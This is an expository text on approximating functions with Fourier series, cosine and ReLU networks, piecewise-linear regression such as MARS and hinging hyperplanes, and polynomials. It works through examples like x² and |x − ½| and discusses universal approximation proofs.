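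The smoother a periodic function is, the faster its Fourier coefficients fall as the frequency increases. If f has no jumps, integration by parts shows that its coefficients at frequency k are those of its slope f′ divided by k, with sines and cosines exchanged and some signs changed. If f′ has no jumps either, we can repeat the step and divide by k again. Jumps in the function therefore give coefficients of order 1/k, corners give 1/k², and jumps in the second derivative give 1/k³.

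The uniform error of a partial sum is at most the sum of the sizes of the omitted coefficients. This bound is of order 1/n if f has corners, and of order 1/n² if f has jumps only in its second derivative. Lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology use this argument to prove that the partial sums converge uniformly whenever f has a continuous second derivative. In practice, the ends of the period should also meet smoothly. *Extension of Chebfun to periodic functions* (2015), which describes software for computing with functions, warns that otherwise the series converges very slowly at best.

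### x² as a sum of cosines

On [0, 1], the constant term of the cosine series is the average of f, and the coefficient of cos(kπx) is 2∫₀¹ f(x) cos(kπx) dx. For x², integrating by parts twice gives

x² = 1/3 + Σ 4(−1)ᵏ cos(kπx) / (π²k²), with k = 1, 2, 3, ….

The reflected function is smooth at 0 but has a corner at 1, where its slope changes from 2 to −2, so the coefficients fall as 1/k². The fit is worst at this corner because cos(kπx) equals (−1)ᵏ at x = 1, which makes every omitted term positive, so none cancel. After n cosines, the error there is the sum of 4/(π²k²) over all k above n, about 0.405/(n + ½).

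With 40 cosines the error is 0.01001, and with 41 it is 0.00977. Meeting a tolerance of 0.01 takes 42 parameters (41 cosines and a constant), compared with 100 for equal steps and 99 for steps with chosen breakpoints. At x = 0, where the omitted terms alternate in sign, the error is only about 0.0001. The approximation rate is 1/n, as it was for steps.

The figure of 42 depends on several choices. The standard coefficients minimise the average squared error rather than the uniform error. If we raise the constant from 0.3333 to 0.3381, some of the error at x = 1 moves elsewhere, and 27 cosines are enough. If we add the function x to the basis, the cosines only have to approximate x² − x, which is zero at both ends. Ten cosines with period 1 are then enough, for a total of 12 parameters.

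Fejér's averages do much worse here. They take 294 cosines to get within 0.01, because fading out the high frequencies also weakens the low ones. The averages converge for every continuous target, but the plain partial sums are better for one as well behaved as x².

Smoother targets need even fewer parameters. The curve 3x² − 2x³ also rises from 0 to 1 but is flat at both ends, so its reflection has no corners and its coefficients fall as 1/k⁴. The approximation ½ − 0.493 cos(πx), which has two parameters, is within 0.008 of the curve everywhere. A step function would still need 50 pieces for a tolerance of 0.01, because the total rise is the same.

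### The series as a network

A one-hidden-layer network with one input and a cosine as its activation function computes

g(x) = c + a₁ cos(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₘ cos(wₘx + bₘ).

If we freeze each input weight wₖ at kπ and each constant bₖ at zero, the network is a truncated cosine series. The network for x² has 41 units and 124 weights and biases, of which 82 are frozen and 42 are parameters.

The network doesn't need separate units for sines, because A cos kx + B sin kx is a single cosine of height √(A² + B²), shifted sideways. *Fourier Neural Networks as Function Approximators and Differential Equation Solvers* (2020) uses this to match a network to a full Fourier series term by term. The input weights are the frequencies, the constants inside the units are the shifts, and the output weights are the heights.

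According to *Fourier Learning Machines* (2025), Zhu and Paul built the first network that reproduced a finite Fourier series with pure sines and cosines in 1995, for work on control systems. Earlier researchers mostly wanted activation functions that rise from 0 to 1, which a cosine doesn't do. Gallant and White (1988), in *There Exists a Neural Network That Does Not Make Avoidable Mistakes*, got round this by taking only the rising half of a wave. Their "cosine squasher" is

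ψ(t) = 0 for t < −π/2, ½(1 + sin t) for −π/2 ≤ t ≤ π/2, and 1 for t > π/2.

A group of these units, which *Fourier Learning Machines* calls a "clump", adds up to a complete wave. For u between 0 and 2π,

cos u = 1 − 2ψ(u − π/2) + 2ψ(u − 3π/2).

The first unit lowers the sum from 1 to −1 along the falling half of the cosine wave and then stays constant, while the second raises it back to 1. A longer interval needs one more unit for each additional half-wave, with alternating signs. The sum matches the cosine exactly, whereas steep sigmoids only approximate step functions.

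On [0, 1], cos(kπx) has k half-waves, each of which takes one squashing unit, so the 41 cosines for x² need 1 + 2 + … + 41 = 861 units. That network has 2,584 weights and biases, but only 42 of them depend on the target if we fix the rest in advance.

Gallant and White fixed, or "hardwired", the connections from the inputs to the units in this way. They concluded that such networks have all the approximation properties of Fourier series, and in particular can approximate any square-integrable function (one whose square has a finite integral) to any accuracy. They used "avoidable mistakes" to mean errors that more units could not remove.

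This result covered only one activation function. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, extended it to every squashing function, meaning any function that never decreases and goes from 0 to 1. In their proof, a staircase of arbitrary squashing units approximates the cosine squasher, and cosine squashers add up to cosines. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a general test for universality, then shows that sums of products of cosines can approximate any continuous function, and the identity cos a cos b = ½ cos(a + b) + ½ cos(a − b) turns those products into sums. One of the original proofs that networks are universal thus relies on the universality of sums of cosines.

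### Fitting the frequencies as well

When the frequencies are fixed, the output is a linear function of the coefficients. The squared error on a set of examples is then a convex function of the coefficients, so any local minimum is a best fit. As *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* shows for linear regression, if the examples are varied enough, there is only one minimum, and solving a system of linear equations gives it.

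Training the frequencies makes the basis adaptive, but the error is no longer convex. Suppose the target is cos(20πx), which makes ten full waves on [0, 1], and the network is the single unit cos(wx). With Δ = w − 20π, the average squared error is roughly 1 − (sin Δ)/Δ. This is zero at Δ = 0, but it also has local minima on both sides because the sine oscillates. Gradient descent started at 11.5 waves stops at about 11.2, where no small change in frequency improves the overlap with the target. The error there is 0.87, although the exact answer is a little over one wave away.

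The sum of two truncated series with the same frequencies is another series of the same length. DeVore and colleagues point out that networks of a fixed size lack this property. Two networks with m units each may use 2m different frequencies between them, and their sum then needs 2m units.

In exchange, an adaptive basis may need fewer functions. The blog post *Adaptive Basis Functions* illustrates this with the wiggly function x(x − 1)(sin 13x + (1 − x) cos 23x), sampled at 101 points on [0, 1]. A sum of fixed sines and cosines with 21 coefficients had a total squared error of 0.155. Seven sigmoids with adjustable positions and widths, also 21 parameters, had an error of 0.000125 in the best of ten attempts.

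However, the waves in this test were sin nx and cos nx with n at most 10. On [0, 1], the fastest of them completes only 1.6 cycles, but the target contains a wave that completes 3.7. A constant and the 20 cosines cos(πx) to cos(20πx), also with 21 parameters in total, would reduce the error to about 0.0002. Most of the apparent advantage of the adaptive sigmoids therefore comes from the poor choice of frequencies for the fixed waves. The example still shows that adaptive functions can make up for not knowing which frequencies to choose.

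### Waves with many inputs

With d inputs, a wave is a cosine or sine of k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + k_d x_d, and its frequency is the list of whole numbers k₁, …, k_d. If each number can range from −m to m, there are (2m + 1)ᵈ lists. Reversing all the signs in a list gives the same pair of waves, so there is one cosine and one sine for every two lists, and the number of coefficients is also (2m + 1)ᵈ. For m = 10, the number of coefficients is 21 with one input, 441 with two and about 1.7 × 10¹³ with ten.

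Some targets don't use all these waves. The average of the squares of ten inputs, which needed 10²⁰ cells on a uniform grid, is an average of ten one-input functions, so its cosine series has no waves that mix inputs. A total of 411 numbers, 41 cosine coefficients for each input and one constant, brings the error below 0.01. But someone has to know beforehand that the mixed waves are unnecessary, and with that knowledge ten separate staircases, one for each input, would also avoid the huge grid. A network with trainable frequencies can search for the useful waves without this knowledge, though the search may fail.

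### A comparison from 2019

In *Fourier Neural Networks*, Zhumekenov, Uteuliyeva and colleagues (2019) tested whether imitating Fourier series makes networks better in practice. They compared an ordinary sigmoid network with three Fourier-style ones. The first used Gallant and White's squasher. The second, from Silvescu (1999), multiplied cosines, one for each input. The third, from Liu (2013), added sines and cosines with trainable frequencies. In the approximation tests, every network had one hidden layer of 100 to 800 units and trained on 500,000 examples of a known function.

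For the function |x| between −π and π, the sigmoid network had the lowest average squared error of the four. But the truncated Fourier series' error falls much faster as terms are added. It falls as n⁻³, so doubling the number of terms divides it by about eight. A curve fitted to the Gallant–White network's errors fell only as n^(−0.48), so doubling the units divided the error by about 1.4.

Training causes most of this gap. With n units, clumps set by hand could reproduce about √(n/2) of the series' cosines, and the error would then fall as n^(−1.5). Zhumekenov and colleagues also attribute results that fall short of theory to the training algorithm. They concede that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the formula for the Fourier coefficients uses the target itself, while a network is trained only on examples.

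The other function had 100 inputs. It was 1 within distance 1 of the origin and 0 elsewhere, and the examples came from within distance 2. The fitted error of the Gallant–White network fell as n^(−0.33), while the upper bound proved for the truncated series falls only as n^(−1/100). At the bound's rate, halving the error would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as many terms. Zhumekenov and colleagues concluded that networks can do much better than series when there are many inputs.

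The experiment is weak evidence for this. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 fills only 1/2¹⁰⁰ of a ball of radius 2. If the examples were spread uniformly, as the description states, almost certainly none of them fell in the region where the function is 1. A network that always output 0 would then have scored perfectly, so the test hardly measured how well networks approximate the function.

The other two tests used real data. In one, a network with 64 hidden units had to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST. In the other, small recurrent networks (which read a text word by word) of four sizes had to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The word-prediction scores are perplexities, where lower is better.

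| Activation | Digits recognised | Perplexity across the four sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 96.48% | 118.6 to 128.0 |
| Gallant and White | 96.95% | 119.6 to 132.8 |
| Silvescu | 96.59% | 125.9 to 144.4 |
| Liu | 96.38% | 139.3 to 165.7 |

The differences on digits were not statistically significant. On text, the sigmoid was best at every size, though sometimes by only about one point. Zhumekenov and colleagues suggest that pure cosines are harder to optimise, and that the squasher loses information because it is completely flat outside its rising part. In the network they checked, about 8% of the units' inputs fell in the flat regions.

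These were small networks, and the results don't rule out advantages for waves in other settings. Davis and Motamed (2022) list sinusoidal representation networks and Fourier neural operators among the popular architectures that their survey, *Approximation Power of Deep Neural Networks*, leaves out. *Fourier Learning Machines* proposes a newer design for scientific problems, with frequencies that need not be whole-number multiples of a common one. Scientific problems often involve smooth or periodic functions, for which waves are a natural basis.

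## Piecewise-linear regression and ReLU networks

Most data analysis starts with neither steps nor waves but with a straight line. Linear regression chooses the line's slope and height to make the squared error on a set of examples as small as possible. If the data bend, the simplest remedy is to let the line bend too. We do this by adding hinge terms max(0, x − t), written (x − t)₊ for short, which are zero up to the breakpoint t and then rise with slope 1. A broken line with k breakpoints is

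g(x) = α + βx + c₁(x − t₁)₊ + c₂(x − t₂)₊ + … + cₖ(x − tₖ)₊.

The slope is β to the left of all the breakpoints. It changes by c₁ at t₁, by c₂ at t₂, and so on. For example, if electricity costs 20 cents per unit for the first 100 units and 30 cents per unit after that, the bill in cents for x units is the broken line 20x + 10(x − 100)₊. The pieces always meet, because a hinge term changes the slope at its breakpoint without causing a jump.

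### The same line as a network

A hinge term is a ReLU unit with input weight 1 and constant −t. The term βx takes one more unit, β·max(0, x), which equals βx on [0, 1] because x is never negative there. Every broken line on [0, 1] is therefore a one-hidden-layer ReLU network.

The translation also works in the other direction. A unit a·max(0, wx + b) with one input and a nonzero weight w has its breakpoint at t = −b/w. If w is positive, the unit equals aw(x − t)₊, which is a hinge term. If w is negative, the unit is on to the left of t instead, and the identity (t − x)₊ = (x − t)₊ − (x − t) turns it into a hinge term plus a straight line. For example, 2·max(0, 1.5 − 3x) equals 3 − 6x + 6(x − 0.5)₊. Adding up all the units gives a complete dictionary:

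| Broken line | ReLU network |
|---|---|
| Breakpoint t | −b/w |
| Change of slope at t | a times the size of w |
| Slope β at the far left | sum of aw over the units with negative w |
| Constant α | c plus the sum of ab over the units with negative w |

So with one input, the two families contain the same functions. Approximation theorists call broken lines with adjustable breakpoints free-knot linear splines. In *Equidistribution-based training of Free Knot Splines and ReLU Neural Networks*, Appella, Arridge and colleagues (2024) conclude that these splines and the networks have the same theoretical expressivity.

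The network uses more parameters than a broken line to represent the same function. According to DeVore and colleagues, W units produce at most W + 1 pieces and can produce any broken line with W pieces. The network has 3W + 1 parameters, while a broken line with W pieces has 2W. Most of the surplus is redundant, because doubling w and b and halving a leaves a unit's contribution unchanged. Removing one redundant parameter per unit leaves 2W + 1. Plonka, Riebe and Kolomoitsev (2022), in *Spline Representation and Redundancies of One-Dimensional ReLU Neural Network Models*, prove that the remaining parameters are independent, even in deeper networks. A broken line with W + 1 pieces would take 2W + 2 parameters. The network has one fewer because its slope at the far left depends on the changes of slope.

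### The error of joining the dots

The easiest way to choose a broken line is to mark points on the graph of f and join them. The error depends on how much f curves between the points.

Take a piece from p to q of width h, and let ℓ be the straight line that agrees with f at both ends. Fix a point x in between and choose the number K so that

φ(s) = f(s) − ℓ(s) − K(s − p)(s − q)

is zero at s = x. It is also zero at p and q, which makes three zeros. Between any two zeros of a smooth function there is a point where its slope is zero, so φ′ has at least two zeros and φ″ at least one, say at z. The line ℓ has no second derivative to speak of, and that of (s − p)(s − q) is 2, so f″(z) = 2K. Since φ(x) = 0, it follows that

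f(x) − ℓ(x) = ½ f″(z)(x − p)(x − q).

Between p and q, |(x − p)(x − q)| is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4, so the error on the piece is at most h²·max|f″|/8.

For x² the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the error at the middle of each piece is exactly h²/4. Five equal pieces have h = 0.2 and an error of 0.01, the tolerance that took 100 equal steps. The slopes of the five pieces are 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1.4 and 1.8, so the formula is

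g(x) = 0.2x + 0.4[(x − 0.2)₊ + (x − 0.4)₊ + (x − 0.6)₊ + (x − 0.8)₊].

With the breakpoints fixed in advance, g has six free parameters: the constant (here zero), the first slope and four hinge coefficients. The plain cosine series needed 42. Written as a network, g has five units and 16 weights and biases, ten of which are fixed.

Five pieces are one more than necessary. Lowering the line that joins the dots by half its largest error halves that error, as it did for a single line. Four equal pieces, lowered by 1/128, come within 0.008 of x². Three pieces can't reach 0.01, because one would be at least ⅓ wide, and the best straight line on a piece that wide is off by at least 1/72, or about 0.014.

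### Why lines beat steps, and when

On a narrow piece of width h, a smooth function is nearly a sloping line. Approximating it by a constant ignores the slope, so the error is proportional to h. With a sloping line, the error comes only from the change in slope across the piece. That change is proportional to h and acts over a distance of at most h, so the error is proportional to h². With n equal pieces, the error therefore shrinks like 1/n² for broken lines and 1/n for step functions. The difference in the number of pieces needed grows as the tolerance shrinks. To get within 0.0001 of x², a broken line through points on the curve needs 50 equal pieces, while a step function needs 10,000.

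The argument relies on a bounded second derivative. If we know only that the target is never steeper than L, it could be a zigzag of slopes L and −L that returns to zero at every one of the evenly spaced breakpoints. The line through its values at the breakpoints is then flat and misses the peaks by L/(2n), the same as the error bound for step functions.

The square root is a less contrived example. It is smooth everywhere except at 0, where its graph is vertical. If we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal pieces, a straight line between the endpoints of the first piece has a maximum error of 1/(4√n), so a tolerance of 0.01 takes 625 pieces. A step function needs 2,500 equal steps, only four times as many, and its error also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

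*On Sharpness of Error Bounds for Single Hidden Layer Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018) treats threshold and ReLU networks as classical free-knot splines, piecewise constant for threshold networks and piecewise linear for ReLU networks. It then constructs target functions for which the general error bounds cannot be improved, so the limits on approximation by step functions and piecewise-linear functions also apply to the networks.

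### Fixed breakpoints and fitted ones

Equal spacing wastes pieces on √x, as it did with steps, because the function bends sharply only near 0. If we instead make each piece as wide as the tolerance allows, seven pieces are enough, with breakpoints at 0.0016, 0.0144, 0.0576, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.7056. They take 14 parameters (eight heights and six breakpoints), compared with 626 for the equal pieces. With suitable breakpoints, the error also shrinks as 1/n² again. For x², equal pieces are already the best choice because the curvature is the same everywhere.

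Fitting the breakpoints, like fitting frequencies, makes the best fit harder to find. Ordinary least squares has a single solution when the breakpoints are fixed, as long as the examples are spread across the pieces, but the error can have several local minima when the breakpoints are fitted too.

A small example shows this. Let the target be 0 up to ⅓, rise in a straight line to 1 at ⅔ and stay there, and suppose we have only one breakpoint to place. For each position, least squares gives the best coefficients. With the breakpoint at ½, bending the line doesn't help, because the target is unchanged by a half-turn about its midpoint and a bend there would worsen the fit on one side as much as it improved it on the other. The average squared error is 0.0206, the same as for a straight line. It falls to 0.0159 if the breakpoint is near 0.22 or near 0.78. A search that only goes downhill ends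 at whichever of these two minima is on the side of ½ where it started. Here they are equally good, but with a slightly lopsided target one would be worse, and the search could end there.

ReLU networks also have breakpoints, and so they have the same difficulty. The blog post *Understanding the Universal Approximation Theorem for single variable real valued functions* first builds a broken line for the sine function between 1 and 4 by hand, with four equal pieces, and then trains a network with nine ReLU units on the same curve. In a good run the network ended up with five of the ten pieces possible with nine units, and the pieces were shorter where the sine bends more. In some other runs training stopped at a single straight line, which is plain linear regression.

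A second difficulty arises wherever the breakpoints are placed. The hinges (x − 0.50)₊ and (x − 0.51)₊ never differ by more than 0.01 on [0, 1], so raising one coefficient and lowering the other by the same amount barely changes the output, and gradient descent makes very slow progress on such combinations. *ReLUs Are Sufficient for Learning Implicit Neural Representations* (2024) attributes slow convergence to such nearly identical units. Appella and colleagues find that training degrades rapidly as the network gets wider, often leaving its approximation much poorer than that of a free-knot spline, even though both could represent the same functions.

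The difference lies in how we describe the line. Instead of changes of slope, we can use its heights at the breakpoints. Each height then multiplies a tent function, which is 1 at its own breakpoint, 0 at all the others and straight in between. With equal spacing h, the tent at t is

[(x − t + h)₊ − 2(x − t)₊ + (x − t − h)₊] / h,

so it is just a combination of three hinges. *Controlled Learning of Pointwise Nonlinearities in Neural-Network-Like Architectures* (2024) uses tents for this reason, and keeps the breakpoints fixed during the fit because adjusting them makes the problem "highly non-convex". Hinges and tents give the same broken lines with the same number of coefficients, yet one description is considerably easier to fit than the other. Neither universality nor a count of parameters would reveal this.

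### Fitted breakpoints in classical statistics

Statisticians were fitting breakpoints long before ReLU networks became popular, so neural networks did not introduce adjustable breakpoints to regression. In segmented regression, statisticians estimate the point at which a trend changes, such as the dose at which a drug starts to have an effect, together with the slopes on either side.

*Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines* (Friedman, 1991) automated the search for several inputs. The method, MARS, starts from a constant. At each step it tries every observed value t of every input x as a breakpoint, adding the pair (x − t)₊ and (t − x)₊ and refitting all the coefficients by least squares. It keeps the pair that reduces the error most. After building a deliberately oversized model, MARS repeatedly removes the term that matters least, then returns the best model found along the way. Trying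 every candidate position keeps the search for the next breakpoint from getting stuck in a local minimum, but choosing pairs one at a time doesn't guarantee the best combination.

Friedman developed MARS from the method behind decision trees, which splits the inputs into boxes and predicts a constant in each. He mainly changed two things: he replaced the method's step function with a hinge, which is a broken line, and he kept the old terms when adding new ones. Friedman thought that the jumps between boxes severely limit a tree's accuracy, and that making the function continuous is usually enough to improve it dramatically.

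MARS can also multiply a new pair of hinges by a term already in the model, so that the effect of one input depends on another. A product such as (x₁ − t)₊(x₂ − s)₊ is curved, so a ReLU network can only approximate it. Without these products, a MARS model is a one-hidden-layer ReLU network in which each unit takes a single input. *Exploiting Spline Models for the Training of Fully Connected Layers* (2021) uses this connection by running MARS on the data and then building a ReLU network from the result.

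Breiman (1993), in *Hinging Hyperplanes for Regression, Classification, and Function Approximation*, came even closer to a modern network. Breiman's hinge function is two planes joined along a line, or the equivalent in higher dimensions. It is the larger or the smaller of two linear functions u and v. Since max(u, v) = v + (u − v)₊, it consists of a linear function and one ReLU unit. A sum of K hinge functions is therefore a linear function plus K ReLU units, each with its own fitted direction, which is an early case of learned features. Breiman offered this as an alternative to neural networks, which at the time usually meant networks of sigmoids.

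Breiman's method for finding a hinge was new. We split the examples with an arbitrary plane and fit a linear function to each side by least squares. The two functions are equal along some new plane, which becomes the next split, and we repeat until the split stops moving. In 400 trials on noiseless data from a single hinge, with 6 or 12 inputs, Breiman found the right hinge every time. When only 20 examples lay on one side of a hinge in 12 dimensions, the method missed it in 13 of 100 trials. Breiman concedes that the method is not guaranteed to find the best fit for a sum of several hinges.

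Breiman claims in the abstract that computing times are "several orders of magnitude" below those of a network with similarly many parameters. The one comparison on real data, recognising ten vowels from two sound frequencies, showed only about a fivefold speedup over a sigmoid network. The hinges made 18.6% errors on new examples and the network 21.0%. Breiman designed the simulated regression examples so that a network could fit them well, but didn't run a network on them. The paper is good evidence that fitted hinges worked in 1993, but its support for the claim that they beat networks is rather weak.

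### Creases in several dimensions

With several inputs, a ReLU unit is zero on one half-space and slopes upward on the other, so its graph has a straight crease. As long as the same units are on, a ReLU network only scales and adds its inputs. The network therefore computes a continuous piecewise-linear function at any depth, which means the function is linear on each of finitely many polytopes (regions with flat sides).

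In a network with one hidden layer, these regions are the cells between the creases. Ten lines can cut the plane into as many as 56 cells, but a network with ten units and two inputs has only 41 parameters, so the slopes in the cells can't all be set independently. DeVore and colleagues show that a piecewise-linear function is a one-hidden-layer network plus a linear function exactly when every crease runs straight across the whole space and the change in slope across each crease is the same along its whole length. Two more units can supply the linear function.

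A one-hidden-layer ReLU network can represent the larger of two inputs, which equals x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)₊ and has one crease, along the line x₁ = x₂. It cannot represent max(0, x₁, x₂), because that function has three creases that meet at the origin and end there. It also cannot represent a pyramid standing on a flat plain. DeVore and colleagues prove that, with two or more inputs, any one-hidden-layer ReLU network that is zero outside a bounded region is zero everywhere. So these networks are identical to piecewise-linear regression with one input, but not with two or more.

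*Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) points out that a ReLU network with one hidden layer falls short only when the representation must be exact, since the universal approximation theorem still applies. The network can approximate a crease that ends partway across the input space, but it needs more and more creases as the approximation gets closer.

The classical way to fit a piecewise-linear surface is to cover the domain with triangles and choose a height at each corner. The three heights fix the plane over each triangle. Raising one corner adds a pyramid over the triangles that meet there and leaves the rest of the surface unchanged, whereas changing one unit of a network changes the output on a whole half-space. However, the number of heights grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is an example of the curse of dimensionality. With d inputs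 and K breakpoints inside the range of each, a regular grid has (K + 2)ᵈ corners, and Friedman gets the same number of coefficients for products of broken lines. The four breakpoints that sufficed for x² give 6 coefficients with one input, 36 with two and about 60 million with ten.

A network with two hidden layers can represent the pyramids. For instance, max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) is 1 at the origin and 0 outside a diamond around it. Four units in the first layer produce the two absolute values, since |x| = x₊ + (−x)₊, and one unit in the second layer replaces negative values of 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| with zero.

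Until recently, it was unclear how many layers more complicated surfaces require. The known constructions used more layers as the number of inputs grew, and in 2023 this was conjectured to be unavoidable. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that two hidden layers can represent every continuous piecewise-linear function exactly, with any number of inputs. A ReLU network with two hidden layers can therefore represent every surface over a finite triangulation that extends continuously in flat pieces to the whole space, and the difference between the two methods is again in how they describe and find the surface.

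Networks that compute the same function can also differ greatly in size. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit network with two hidden layers that computes the largest of N numbers. For ten numbers, the formula puts more than a trillion units in the second layer. Comparing the numbers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, takes four hidden layers and about thirty units.

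## Polynomials and the general test for universality

The only parameters of a polynomial of degree n in one input, c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + … + cₙxⁿ, are its n + 1 coefficients. In 1885 Karl Weierstrass proved that, for every continuous function on a closed bounded interval and every tolerance, some polynomial stays within that tolerance of the function on the whole interval. This was a universal approximation theorem a century before the ones for neural networks, and two of the standard proofs for networks rely on it or on its generalisation. It does not establish that a polynomial fitted to noisy data is a good one.

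### Bernstein's proof

Sergei Bernstein found a short proof in 1912. Let f be continuous on [0, 1], and take a coin that lands heads with probability x. Toss it n times and let K be the number of heads. The proportion K/n is usually close to x, so f(K/n) is usually close to f(x). The average of f(K/n) over all possible outcomes is

Bₙ(x) = Σ f(k/n) · C(n, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k = 0, 1, …, n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tosses are heads. This is a polynomial in x, called the Bernstein polynomial of degree n, and it uses only the values of f at n + 1 evenly spaced points.

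To bound the error, choose δ so that f changes by at most ε/2 between inputs less than δ apart. If K/n lands within δ of x, then f(K/n) is off by at most ε/2. If it lands further away, f(K/n) is off by at most R, the difference between the largest and smallest values of f. The variance of K/n is x(1 − x)/n, which is at most 1/(4n), so by Chebyshev's inequality the second case has a probability of at most 1/(4nδ²). Therefore

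|Bₙ(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε/2 + R/(4nδ²),

which is at most ε once n reaches R/(2εδ²). As in Fejér's proof for waves, the approximation is a true average of values of f, with nearly all the weight close to x.

### Four answers for x²

For x², the average of (K/n)² is the square of the mean plus the variance, so

Bₙ(x) = x² + x(1 − x)/n.

The error is largest at x = ½, where it equals 1/(4n). A tolerance of 0.01 therefore requires n = 25, which uses 26 values of the target. But x² is already a polynomial, so three coefficients represent it exactly. B₂₅ itself simplifies to the quadratic 0.96x² + 0.04x because the higher powers cancel.

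The general bound in the proof is far worse. For x² and a tolerance of 0.01, we can take δ = 0.0025 and R = 1, and the formula then gives degree 8,000,000. Jackson's theorem, a sharper result about the best polynomial of each degree, guarantees that degree 600 is enough. The numbers 8,000,000, 600, 25 and 2 are all correct upper bounds on the degree needed. A count taken from a proof shows only that a certain size is enough, so when a proof about networks uses an enormous number of units, that number may reflect the method of proof more than the size a network has to be.

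### Two targets that favour different families

The function |x − ½| reverses the advantage. Two ReLU units represent it exactly as max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x). A polynomial is smooth everywhere, so it can only approximate the corner at ½. Bernstein showed in 1914 that the best polynomial of degree m misses |x| on [−1, 1] by about 0.28/m when m is large. Rescaling to [0, 1] halves the error, to about 0.14/m for |x − ½|. To get within 0.01, the best polynomial needs degree 14, while the Bernstein polynomials need a degree of about 1,600.

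With all basis functions fixed in advance, the numbers of parameters for a uniform error of at most 0.01 are:

| Method | x² | Distance from ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 100 | 50 |
| Plain cosine series | 42 | 23 |
| Broken line, equal pieces | 5 | 3 |
| Polynomial | 3 | 15 |

The gap widens as the tolerance shrinks. At 0.0001, the broken line for x² has 37 parameters, while the polynomial still has three. For |x − ½|, the broken line still has three and the polynomial has about 1,400. So no family needs the fewest parameters for every target, and the result of a comparison on a single target depends on which target is chosen.

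This example slightly favors the broken line, because dividing the interval into two equal pieces happens to put a breakpoint exactly at the corner. For |x − 0.37|, we would also have to fit the breakpoint, for a total of four parameters.

### The Stone–Weierstrass checklist

Bernstein's argument is specific to polynomials. In the twentieth century Marshall Stone extended Weierstrass's theorem into a general test, now called the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. A family of functions on a closed bounded domain, with any number of inputs, is universal if it meets four conditions:

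- Every member is continuous.
- At each point, at least one member is not zero.
- Sums, constant multiples and products of members are also members.
- For any two different points, some member has different values there.

The second and fourth conditions are clearly necessary. For instance, if every member had the same value at two points, no member could come close to a target with very different values there. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because it requires the product of any two members to be a member too.

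Polynomials satisfy the test. Sums and products of polynomials are polynomials, and the constant polynomial 1 is never zero. Any two different points differ in at least one input, and that input is itself a polynomial that takes different values at the two points. This extends Weierstrass's theorem to any number of inputs.

Sums of sines and cosines pass the test because the product of two waves is a sum of two waves. Over one full period, though, every wave has the same value at both ends, so the fourth condition fails for the two endpoints. The targets of a Fourier series therefore have to be periodic.

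Sutherland applies the checklist to sums of exponentials, a₁exp(w₁·x) + … + aₘexp(wₘ·x). The product of exp(w·x) and exp(v·x) is another exponential, exp((w + v)·x), and exponentials are never zero. The function exp((p − q)·x) separates two distinct points p and q, because its value at p is exp(‖p − q‖²) times its value at q, where ‖p − q‖ is the distance between them. These sums are one-hidden-layer networks with the exponential as activation function, so the checklist proves a universal approximation theorem for networks in a few lines.

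Passing the test is sufficient for universality but not necessary. Step functions fail the first condition. Broken lines fail the third, because the product of two sloping lines is a curve. Both families are universal anyway. (Another version of the theorem allows maxima and minima in place of products, and broken lines pass that one.)

### How Hornik, Stinchcombe and White used it

Sigmoid networks also fail the third condition, since the product of two sigmoid units is not in general a finite weighted sum of sigmoid units. Hornik and colleagues therefore started with networks that multiply the outputs of units together before adding. These networks meet all the conditions with any continuous, non-constant activation function. Even σ(t) = t works, and the network is then a polynomial.

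The harder step was to remove the products again, which they did using cosines, as described earlier. Sutherland sketches an alternative that starts from the sum of exponentials. Each term exp(w·x) depends on the inputs only through the number w·x, so a one-input network of sigmoids can replace it. The sum of these networks is a network with one hidden layer.

Hornik and colleagues opened their paper by asking whether the successes of networks reflected some fundamental capability or were flukes. They concluded that the successes were "not just flukes" but reflected universal approximation. They thus made the familiar inference from universality to success in one of the theorem's founding papers. But the test they used for universality applies to polynomials first, and with less work.

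### Why a polynomial activation function fails

In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) found the condition for universality, which is that the activation function must not be a polynomial. The function may have jumps, within mild limits.

Polynomials are universal because their degree can grow with the accuracy required, as Weierstrass's theorem allows. In a single-layer network with a polynomial activation, adding units does not raise the degree. With σ(t) = t², for example, every such network is a quadratic in the inputs. The best quadratic approximation to |x − ½| on [0, 1] has a maximum error of 1/16, so no number of units can bring the error below that. Quadratics fail the third condition on the checklist because the product of two quadratics can have degree four.

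The degree can grow if the network gets deeper. Two successive squarings give degree four, three give degree eight, and so on. Squaring also provides multiplication, because

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4,

and with sums and products a network can build any polynomial. Park and Wojtowytsch (2022), in *Qualitative Neural Network Approximation over R and C*, prove a version of this for residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. With any polynomial activation function of degree two or more, these networks become universal as the depth grows, even though each layer has only a fixed number of units.

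### Building powers from sigmoids

The other half of the proof by Leshno and colleagues shows that networks with any other activation function are universal, and it does so by building polynomials. Suppose that there is one input and that σ is smooth. The difference quotient

[σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)] / h

is a network with two units. As h shrinks, it approaches the derivative with respect to the weight w, which is x·σ′(wx + b). Differentiating k times in this way gives xᵏσ⁽ᵏ⁾(wx + b), where σ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative of σ. At w = 0 this is just xᵏ times the constant σ⁽ᵏ⁾(b). Since σ is not a polynomial, for every k there is some b at which this constant is not zero. Networks can therefore approximate every power of x, hence every polynomial, and by Weierstrass's theorem every continuous function.

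When the activation function has corners or jumps, Leshno and colleagues first smooth it by averaging many slightly shifted copies. A network can approximate this average. For several inputs, they use the fact that sums of one-input functions of w·x can approximate any continuous target.

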